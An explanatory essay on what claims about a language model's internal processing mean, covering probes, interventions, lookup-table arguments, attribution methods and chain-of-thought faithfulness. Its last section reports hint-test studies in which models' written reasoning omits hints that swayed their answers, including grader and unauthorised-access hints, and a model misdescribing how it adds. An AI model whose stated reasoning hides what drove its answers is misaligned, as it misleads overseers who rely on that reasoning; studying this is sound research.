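# How an AI model processes information: what such claims mean and what evidence supports them

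## Five things a claim about a model's processing can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its developers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the program does, so even the developers can't tell how it reaches an answer just by looking at those numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out how it does. The public hears the results as claims like "the model plans ahead" or "the model works it out step by step". Such a claim can mean several different things, some much harder to establish than others.

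Addition shows the problem on a small scale. Take two programs that add any pair of numbers from 10 to 99. One holds a table with 8,100 entries, one for each ordered pair. Given 47 and 36, it goes to the entry for that pair and prints 83. The other follows the school method: 7 plus 6 makes 13, write the 3, carry the 1, then 4 plus 3 plus 1 makes 8. The two programs print the same answer for every one of the 8,100 inputs, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing answers. Yet the table program never computes a carry. (The philosopher Ned Block built a well-known argument on a vastly larger table of this kind, one that holds whole conversations.)

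The standard vocabulary for this difference comes from research on vision. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, used a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand a device. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because of how shopping works: buying nothing costs nothing, neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is how the device writes numbers and the algorithm it applies to them, for instance Arabic numerals and adding from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A cash register and a child with a pencil may run the same algorithm on very different hardware. The table program and the carrying program, by contrast, can run on the same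 laptop and compute the same function, and they differ only at the middle level.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this into a standard for judging computer models of the mind. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) defines two systems as weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Infinitely many algorithms can compute any function, so weak equivalence does not show that two systems use the same one.

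Moving from a weak claim to a strong one depends in large part on evidence about intermediate states, which a system passes through between question and answer. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, accepted recordings of people thinking aloud as evidence of such states, but warned that people rationalise afterwards and leave steps out. He also insisted that no description of a process is neutral, because every algorithm presupposes some set of operations that count as single steps. Both points also apply to language models.

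The meanings of these terms have started to change. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) uses "strong equivalence" for a match on seven features of problem-solving activity, such as trial and revision. It calls Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence". Its reason is that a brain and a language model will not share an algorithm and do not need to. Below, "strong equivalence" keeps Pylyshyn's meaning.

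### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short groups of digits. It swaps each token for a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta) and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer adds something to the list at each token position. This running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps:

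$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out a rescaling operation. Attention moves information between positions, so the position after an equals sign can receive the earlier digits. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both only add to the stream, so the stream after any layer equals the initial list plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

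An activation, or internal state, is any list of numbers the model computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Activations change with every input, but the weights, the numbers learned during training, stay the same.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. It produces all its text this way, including any reasoning it writes before its answer, so written reasoning counts as output rather than as part of the internal states.

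In one sense, we already know a transformer's algorithm, because it is the arithmetic just described. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that Marr's middle level applies only trivially to a trained network until someone interprets it. Until then, the representations are just the lists of numbers, and the algorithm is just the whole computation from input to logits. Someone who says that a model carries the one is making a further claim, that some quantity in this arithmetic functions as the carry.

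### "The model carries the one"

The least demanding reading of the sentence is a *sensitivity claim*, a claim only that the output depends on a given part or property of the input. Here the property is whether the units digits add up to ten or more. Changing 47 + 31 to 47 + 36 should change the first digit of the answer from 7 to 8. The table program passes this test just as the carrying program does, because a correct table lists 78 for the first sum and 83 for the second.

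Wrong answers seem to reveal more about a model's processing, but only with an added assumption. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry and a digit that is one too high as a carry added where none was needed. This inference works if the model otherwise adds each column correctly, which the study assumes and checks separately. A lookup table of sums with a misprint could produce the same wrong digit without any carrying.

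A *presence claim* is a claim that an internal state contains certain information, in the sense that someone can read it out. Researchers usually test such claims with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct three-digit additions and trained a separate probe for each layer to detect a carry in a given column from the activation at the last position of the prompt. Half the problems involved a carry in that column, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy started to climb around layer 14 and came close to 100% by layer 19 for the units, tens and hundreds. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the carry, but Yan cautions that this does not mean the model executes the human procedure.

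Sensitivity does not imply presence, because a program that goes straight from the pair of numbers to the answer has no intermediate state that could hold a carry. But the two numbers determine the carry, so a clever enough reader could work it out from a memory that holds only 47 and 36. Marr made a related point about numerals. When a number is written in decimal, it is easy to see whether it is a power of ten and harder to see whether it is a power of two. In binary, the reverse is true. Both numerals carry the same information, but the effort needed to extract it differs. A presence claim is therefore only as clear as its account of which state holds the information and what sort of reader could extract it.

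A *use claim* is the claim that the information in a state helps cause the output. It needs its own evidence because a program can store information it never uses. If the table program also worked out the carry, stored it in a variable and never read that variable again, anyone who inspected the memory would find the carry, but erasing it would change none of the answers. Researchers test use claims by intervention, which means changing an internal state during a run and seeing what happens to the output.

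Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. Probes read out the carry with similar accuracy in an early version and in the final one. Dalton then paired problems that had opposite carries into a chosen column and moved internal states from one problem to the other. An intervention counted as a success only if it produced exactly the answer that a flipped carry predicts, with one digit changed and all the others intact. One method, which learns which part of an activation to swap, succeeded on 1 of 64 test pairs (1.6%) in the early version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in the final one. Activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, never succeeded in its main configuration,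 which covered eight tokens at layer 27.

Carry information is present in Olmo, but experiments have not yet shown whether the model uses it. Dalton notes that the model may spread the carry over many places or encode it in a form that these methods miss, and that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

An *algorithm claim* says that the model computes certain intermediate quantities in a certain order. For column addition, these are the sum of the units, then the carry, then the sum of the tens with the carry included. Even if an intervention on the carry worked perfectly, it would not show that the model adds this way. A program could instead use two tables, one listing the answer to every pair of numbers as it would be with a carry and the other as it would be without. It would work out whether there is a carry, then read the whole answer from the matching table. Flipping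 the carry would change its answer to 47 + 36 from 83 to 73, as the school method predicts, even though the program never adds a column of tens. Evidence that a model uses one of the quantities therefore doesn't prove that it follows the rest of the procedure. Anthropic's model Claude appears to add in yet another way, computing a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel.

Researchers can also misidentify the quantity that a state represents. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, describes two-digit addition as a causal model with the carry as one of its variables. It tests that variable with pairs of problems chosen so that a carry appears or disappears. In these pairs, the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did. According to *MIB*, a state that looked like the carry was probably the tens digit. Swapping that state would change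 the output as expected without showing that the model computes a carry as an intermediate step. Pylyshyn's point about single steps applies here too. "Add the column" is one step in the school method, but in a network it may be the joint work of hundreds of units, so a claim about an algorithm has to specify what counts as one step before anyone can test it.

The last kind, an *organisation claim*, is about where and in what form a model stores its knowledge, and what that knowledge shares with other knowledge. Two programs that add by carrying can differ in this respect alone. One calls a single routine for both columns, while the other has separate code for the units and the tens. Both compute the same quantities in the same order, but a bug in the shared routine affects both columns, whereas a bug in the separate code affects only one.

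Questions of this type have partial answers for language models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares the circuits for addition and subtraction. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. At each digit position, the two operations rely on largely distinct sets of MLP neurons. Yan took a probe trained to read the hundreds digit of a sum and applied it to other operations. At its best layers, the probe scored above 80% on multiplication and between 60% and 70% on subtraction, compared with 10% for guessing. The two findings come from different models and methods, and they need not conflict, because separate neurons may produce a digit for each operation and still write it into the residual stream in a similar form.

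Another question about organisation is whether the model represents the carry in the same place as the digits. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a test. While the model works on 347 + 231 = 578, the experimenters replace the state of its tens-digit circuit with the one from 347 + 482 = 829. The answer should become 528 if that circuit handles only the digit, or 628 if it also passes on the carry. Dalton, reviewing the work on addition in language models, reports that nobody had yet found a representation that changes an output digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

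Organisation can matter a good deal in practice. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when a paper label with the word "phone" was stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this error. It made sense once researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

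So none of the five claims follows from the one before it, but some later claims imply earlier ones. If a model computes a carry and then adds it to the tens, some state must contain the carry and affect the answer. If a thorough search found no sign that the model uses such a state, that would count against the algorithm claim. Organisation claims are more independent, since researchers can learn that two skills share neurons without knowing how the model performs either skill.

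### Levels of evidence, and some unsettled names

Recent texts make similar distinctions, though usually fewer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence and illustrates them with a classic test from child psychology. In the test, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the child being tested must say where Maxi will look for it.

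At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model the question and score its answer. A correct answer may come from tracking Maxi's belief, from having seen the test in the training data, or from superficial cues in the wording. At the representational level, they test whether a probe can decode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. The textbook cautions that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model encodes, and that the model may not use what the probe can decode. At the mechanistic level, researchers change the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest but scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights, which limits most of the research to small models and narrow tasks.

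These levels line up well with sensitivity, presence and use. The scheme has no level for algorithm and organisation claims, because its mechanistic level stops at whether the model causally uses the information. Barez and colleagues write that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. Their own main distinction is between behavioural understanding, which rests on input–output pairs from a finite test set and treats the model as a black box, and mechanistic understanding, which rests on activations and weights. They want both because two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, and one may rely on brittle shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

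Van Duijn and colleagues warn in a footnote that the three levels of evidence are similar but not identical to Marr's three levels. Marr's levels are kinds of description, and behavioural evidence can bear on his middle level. For example, Marr used experiments on human perception to reject his own first algorithm for depth vision. Davies and Khakzar instead separate semantic interpretation (which representations a model learns and uses) from algorithmic interpretation (which operations it performs on them). Semantic interpretation therefore covers both the presence of a representation and its use.

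Researchers also use the names of the field inconsistently. According to Davies and Khakzar, "interpretation" and "explanation" used to refer mostly to methods for finding which parts of an input mattered for an output, but shifted towards the study of internals when large pre-trained models arrived. Kästner and Crook treat explainable AI as the broad field and mechanistic interpretability as a strategy it has neglected. Barez and colleagues contrast interpretability with merely observing outputs, but then call work that only observes outputs "behavioural interpretability". From here on, *interpretability* means the study of a model's internal states and computations, and *behavioural testing* means the study of its outputs alone. An *explanation* is any account of why a model produced a particular output, including one the model writes, and it is *faithful* if it matches the process that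 produced the output.

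## What can be inferred from inputs and outputs alone

Most people who use a language model see only its inputs and outputs. Psychologists face a similar limit because they can't directly observe which algorithm a brain uses, so they design experiments in which different processes lead to different choices. The same designs work on language models. They can show what an output depends on and sometimes rule out a process, but many other processes will always fit the results equally well.

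### Experiments that separate processes

In the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning, a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien there for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare flights and the player finds treasure. A player using a "model-free" strategy, which just repeats choices that led to treasure, will take the same ship again. A player using a "model-based" strategy, which keeps track of where the ships usually go, will switch because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. After a normal flight that ends in treasure, both strategies favour the same ship, so only choices made after rare flights can distinguish them.

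The experiment works because it compares rounds in which the ship chosen and the treasure found are the same and only the flight differs. Researchers can match addition problems in the same way. Both 45 + 38 and 41 + 42 make 83, but only the first needs a carry. If a model gets the sums that need a carry wrong more often, the answer itself can't be the reason. The reason could still be the particular digits or how often each sum appeared in the training data, so researchers need many such pairs.

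Errors can distinguish processes that give the same answers when they succeed. People who repeat a list of digits from memory tend to get the first and last digits right and to swap neighbouring ones. A program that stored the list and corrupted digits at random could match their average score, but its errors would show neither pattern.

Unfamiliar cases are a good way to test whether a system is looking up stored answers. A table of two-digit sums has no entry for 147 + 236, while a program that carries from column to column can add the third column the same way. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a carrying program with room for only two columns would fail too.

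In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three leading models of 2025. Each agent did the full set 50 times. For each task, the researchers recorded an overall score and several measures of how the player reached it, such as whether players stayed with a choice after a win and dropped it after a loss, and how much they explored before deciding.

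On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell people from agents on each task and rated them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random person as more likely to be human than a random agent, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers given only the scores averaged 0.55, and classifiers given the process measures averaged 0.88. In the CAPTCHA tasks, for example, people and agents found the target images about equally well but clicked on them in different patterns.

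"Process" here means a pattern in a series of choices, all of which are outputs. The study shows that people and agents with equal scores behave differently, which is a reason not to treat a score as a full description of behaviour. Some of the differences may come from the set-up, because the agents received still screenshots and sent one coded action at a time. Three of the four authors also work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines.

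Models can also learn to imitate these patterns. Rmus and colleagues fine-tuned several open models (trained them further) on human data from three of the tasks. Models trained to predict each human choice differed from people by an average of 0.40 standard deviations on the process measures. When the training also penalised distance from the human averages on those measures, the gap fell to 0.22. The second method lost its advantage on tasks outside its training, where the gaps were 0.62 and 0.66. A difference in such measures is therefore some evidence that two systems work differently, but a match may only show that one system was trained to match the other on them.

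### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an imaginary machine that could imitate a person throughout any hour-long typed conversation. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which the second party always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it repeats this process until the hour ends. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might base them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

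The machine has a sensible reply to every remark, including those nobody will ever make. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of and stored every clever reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. In his view, Martians who think very differently from humans could be intelligent, but a machine that only looks up other people's remarks could not.

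Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe, so the table would be too big to build. He argued that his point still holds because he was attacking a definition, the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

The size of a lookup table matters more to someone who wants to know how an actual system works. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. The person receives messages containing twenty ten-digit numbers each and must send back the total. One book lists every answer. It would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10<sup>100</sup>. Another book is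 a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add.

A shortened version of the big book would almost certainly lack the answer for a randomly chosen list. Even if it held 10<sup>20</sup> answers, which Levesque took to be the limit of what anyone could build, the chance that it contained the list would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>. Correct totals for even a few random lists are therefore overwhelming evidence that the answers were not stored in advance.

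In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) works out how much a limited number of questions can show. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but assumes that storage is limited. If a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, the probability that it gets more than three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen questions right is below $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

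In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how long a lookup table could sustain a conversation. English spoken at ordinary speed carries about 17 bits of information a second, so the table must double in size for every extra 0.06 seconds. A table the size of the universe, storing one bit in each cube about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres wide, would run out after 37 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds once he allows for the time signals take to cross the table. With realistic storage, a table a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

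How much this rules out for a language model depends on the task. A model with eight billion parameters can easily store a table of all two-digit sums, so getting those sums right is no evidence against a table. There are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table of their sums would be far too large for any current model to store. Shieber's statistical argument also requires random questions, but test questions for language models are rarely a random sample, and some may appear in the training data along with their answers.

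Even where a full table is impossible, many compact programs remain possible. Levesque's pamphlet contains a small table. Block suggested combining a modest stock of stored conversations with a set of tricks, which might be enough to match people who are bored or not paying attention. The argument from size shows that a system must have compressed what it learned, but not how. The argument is also not purely behavioural, since a limit on memory is a condition on what happens inside the machine, as Block pointed out.

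### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, which cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and tested Centaur on those participants' choices.

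Their measure was the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, while the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56 and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

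Centaur also did well on tasks that were not in its training data. The data included the two-step task with spaceships but not a version with magic carpets, on which Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model. The data also included games with two slot machines or more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-machine game, Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98 for a specialised model. Binz and colleagues had also kept out the type of reasoning tested by logic problems from a law school admission test. On those problems Centaur beat Llama, scoring 1.65 against 1.92.

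Centaur clearly does more than look up old records, but these results don't show how it makes its choices. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the two-step task by itself, some of its runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as with people. The runs would look the same whether Centaur itself learns from reward in these ways or has learned what each kind of player's choices look like and continues whichever record it has started.

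In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text Centaur received on the four tasks where it had predicted people's choices best. One version left out the instructions but kept the description of each round. Another replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. A third kept only the sequence of key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it received only the key presses. Its predictions were always better with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

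The result with key presses is the strongest evidence. Nothing in that text reveals the task, so on two tasks, patterns in the key presses alone are enough to outperform a model designed for the task. The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence, because the text after it still described a participant who pressed other keys, and anyone trying to predict that participant would also have reason to disregard the instruction. Burr, commenting on the work in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought that it shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

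*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that many of Centaur's tasks are variations on a single task, so success across them is not evidence of generality. A game with three slot machines, for example, differs little from a game with two. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanisms of cognition and that the same approach could fit data from any kind of behaviour, human or not. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than artificial players (64% against 35%). This suggests that it has learned something particular to people, but does not show what mechanisms produce their behaviour.

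Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a model can fit the data well on average and still fail on the comparisons an experiment was designed to make. In the two-step task, for instance, a model could predict most rounds well but be wrong after rare flights. They recommend testing those comparisons directly, and comparing models that differ in one respect, such as architecture or training, to find out which features a model needs to reproduce the human pattern.

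Researchers also have to choose which property of a model to compare with which human measurement. For example, they might use a model's uncertainty about the next word as a proxy for a person's reading time. Shah and colleagues warn that a strong match under one choice may disappear under another.

### Scoring parts of the input

Attribution methods address the narrower question of how much each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to one particular output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach, measuring how much the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Three other, more elaborate methods are widely used.

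*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values and all the others have a baseline value, such as zero. The score of input $i$, out of $n$ inputs in the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

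If we switch the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, the score for input $i$ is the change in the output when input $i$ switches, averaged over every possible order.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights in that formula are the scores.

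*Integrated gradients* start from a baseline input $x'$ and move in a straight line to the real input $x$, adding up how steeply the output $F$ responds to each input along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The AND function, which outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, is a simple test case. With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), switching on the first input leaves the output at 0, and then switching on the second raises it to 1, so the second input gets all the credit. In the reverse order, the first input gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half.

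Integrated gradients need a function that also accepts fractions, such as the product $x_1x_2$. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the slope with respect to each is also $\alpha$. Integrating $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives each input a score of one half. LIME gives the same scores if it weights all four possible input pairs equally, because the best-fitting weighted sum is then $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$.

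Many programs compute AND. One looks up the answer in a table with four rows, another multiplies the inputs, and a third reads the first input, prints 0 if that input is 0, and otherwise prints the second input. The third program handles its two inputs differently, but Shapley values still give each input one half.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, required attribution methods to satisfy *implementation invariance*. Under this axiom, two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different they are inside. Otherwise, they argued, the scores might reflect unimportant details of a network. Algorithm claims are about those details, so a method that satisfies the axiom can support a sensitivity claim but cannot distinguish between two processes that compute the same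 function.

Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because the slope of a function does not depend on how it is computed, even though software usually calculates the slopes by working back through the network's layers. Some other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores back through the layers using their own rules and can give different scores to equivalent networks. That difference alone doesn't show which algorithm either network follows.

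The axiom covers only networks that agree on every input, including inputs that nobody uses. The function $x_1^2x_2$ gives the same outputs as $x_1x_2$ whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Yet integrated gradients attributes two thirds of its output to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$, instead of half to each, because the two functions differ at fractions between 0 and 1.

The same thing happens with addition. Suppose the table program and the carrying program both cover all numbers from 0 to 99, so that any digit can be set to zero. For 47 + 36 = 83, Shapley values assign 40, 7, 30 and 6 to the four digits in both programs. These values do not reflect the carry, even in the program that computes one, because each digit adds the same amount to the total whatever the other digits are.

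Different functions can also have the same attributions. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. At (1, 1), with the same baseline, each input to OR gets a score of one half, just as with AND. But setting one input to zero changes the output of AND but not OR, so the scores alone aren't enough to predict whether that change will affect the output.

### Two challenges to attribution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attributions depend on what a model has learned. Saliency maps are attributions for images that highlight the important pixels. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could not learn any real connection between image and label. A map that explains what a network has learned should change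 a lot in both cases.

Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

Later work made these tests look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results came from the choice of tasks, not the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative maps can pass easily. They also found that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the lower layers' influence, so even a good map should change only partly. A method that fails such a test needs a closer look, but passing doesn't show that its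 explanations are correct.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how the output will respond to small changes in an input.

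For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ both equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. With a baseline of 0, a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases, because there is only one input. But if the input rises slightly above 1, $f$ goes up and $g$ goes down. The score depends on the difference from the baseline, so someone who wants to know the effect of small changes needs the slope at 1 instead.

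Despite the theorem, attribution scores may still be a good guide to a particular model if it is simple enough. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative if it narrows down the functions that a model might be computing. They proved that many popular methods fail this standard unless one can assume that the model is fairly simple. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it directly.

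Attribution is still a good way to decide what to test. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hiring model for which an explanation highlights the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". An employer could test this by changing that word in many applications and comparing the recommendations. Attribution can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. For example, a hospital's system for hiring people to type in patient data accepted only candidates with programming experience, a rule that no standard check for bias would cover. In drug discovery, researchers use attribution scores to choose which stretches of a genome to investigate, then run laboratory experiments to check whether the connection is real.

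## What a model's own account of its reasoning shows

Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. Its reply is another output and may not match the process that produced the answer.

A model can give an account of its reasoning in three ways. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. If a model writes "7 plus 6 is 13, carry the 1" and then "83", the layers that compute the answer can use the line about the carry as input, so that line may have helped cause the answer. A model can also explain an answer after giving it. This explanation can't have caused the answer, and it will be right only if the model can recover what it did or guesses well. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described carrying the one, although its internal states suggest a different method. Finally, a model can report a current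 internal state, such as having the sea in mind, but the conversation may contain nothing that shows whether the report is true.

Pylyshyn worried that people who think aloud leave steps out and rationalise. Researchers now test language models for both faults.

### The hint test

The best-known test of a chain of thought adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. For example, if a model chooses B without a hint and D after a hint for D, but its reasoning defends D purely on the chemistry,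 then the reasoning omits something that affected the answer.

The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five of the hints added text to the question. A sixth moved the wrong option to the top of the list, but it rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of the comparison between hints. The five written hints led models to choose the wrong option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total for those hints. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

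Young took the six kinds of hint from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested two models. By Young's account, the acknowledgement rates in that paper were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The likely reasons for the difference are that Young's hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the version of DeepSeek-R1 available online may have changed in the meantime. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

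The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. Young scored the same cases with a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
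| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted any mention of that opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model noted that a professor favours D but then argued for D from chemistry, the phrase search would count the mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not. The two procedures also rank the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the 12 when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge, with 68.3%, and first under the other procedure, with 98.9%.

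A few models may also have switched answers by chance rather than because of the hint, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate. Young used settings that keep random variation low, but they may not remove it entirely.

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that cited a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. Young also describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may comment on what looks improper and leave out what looks normal. If so, people who read a chain of thought will tend to miss ordinary influences. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to rely on hints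 more often, the models' reasoning mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

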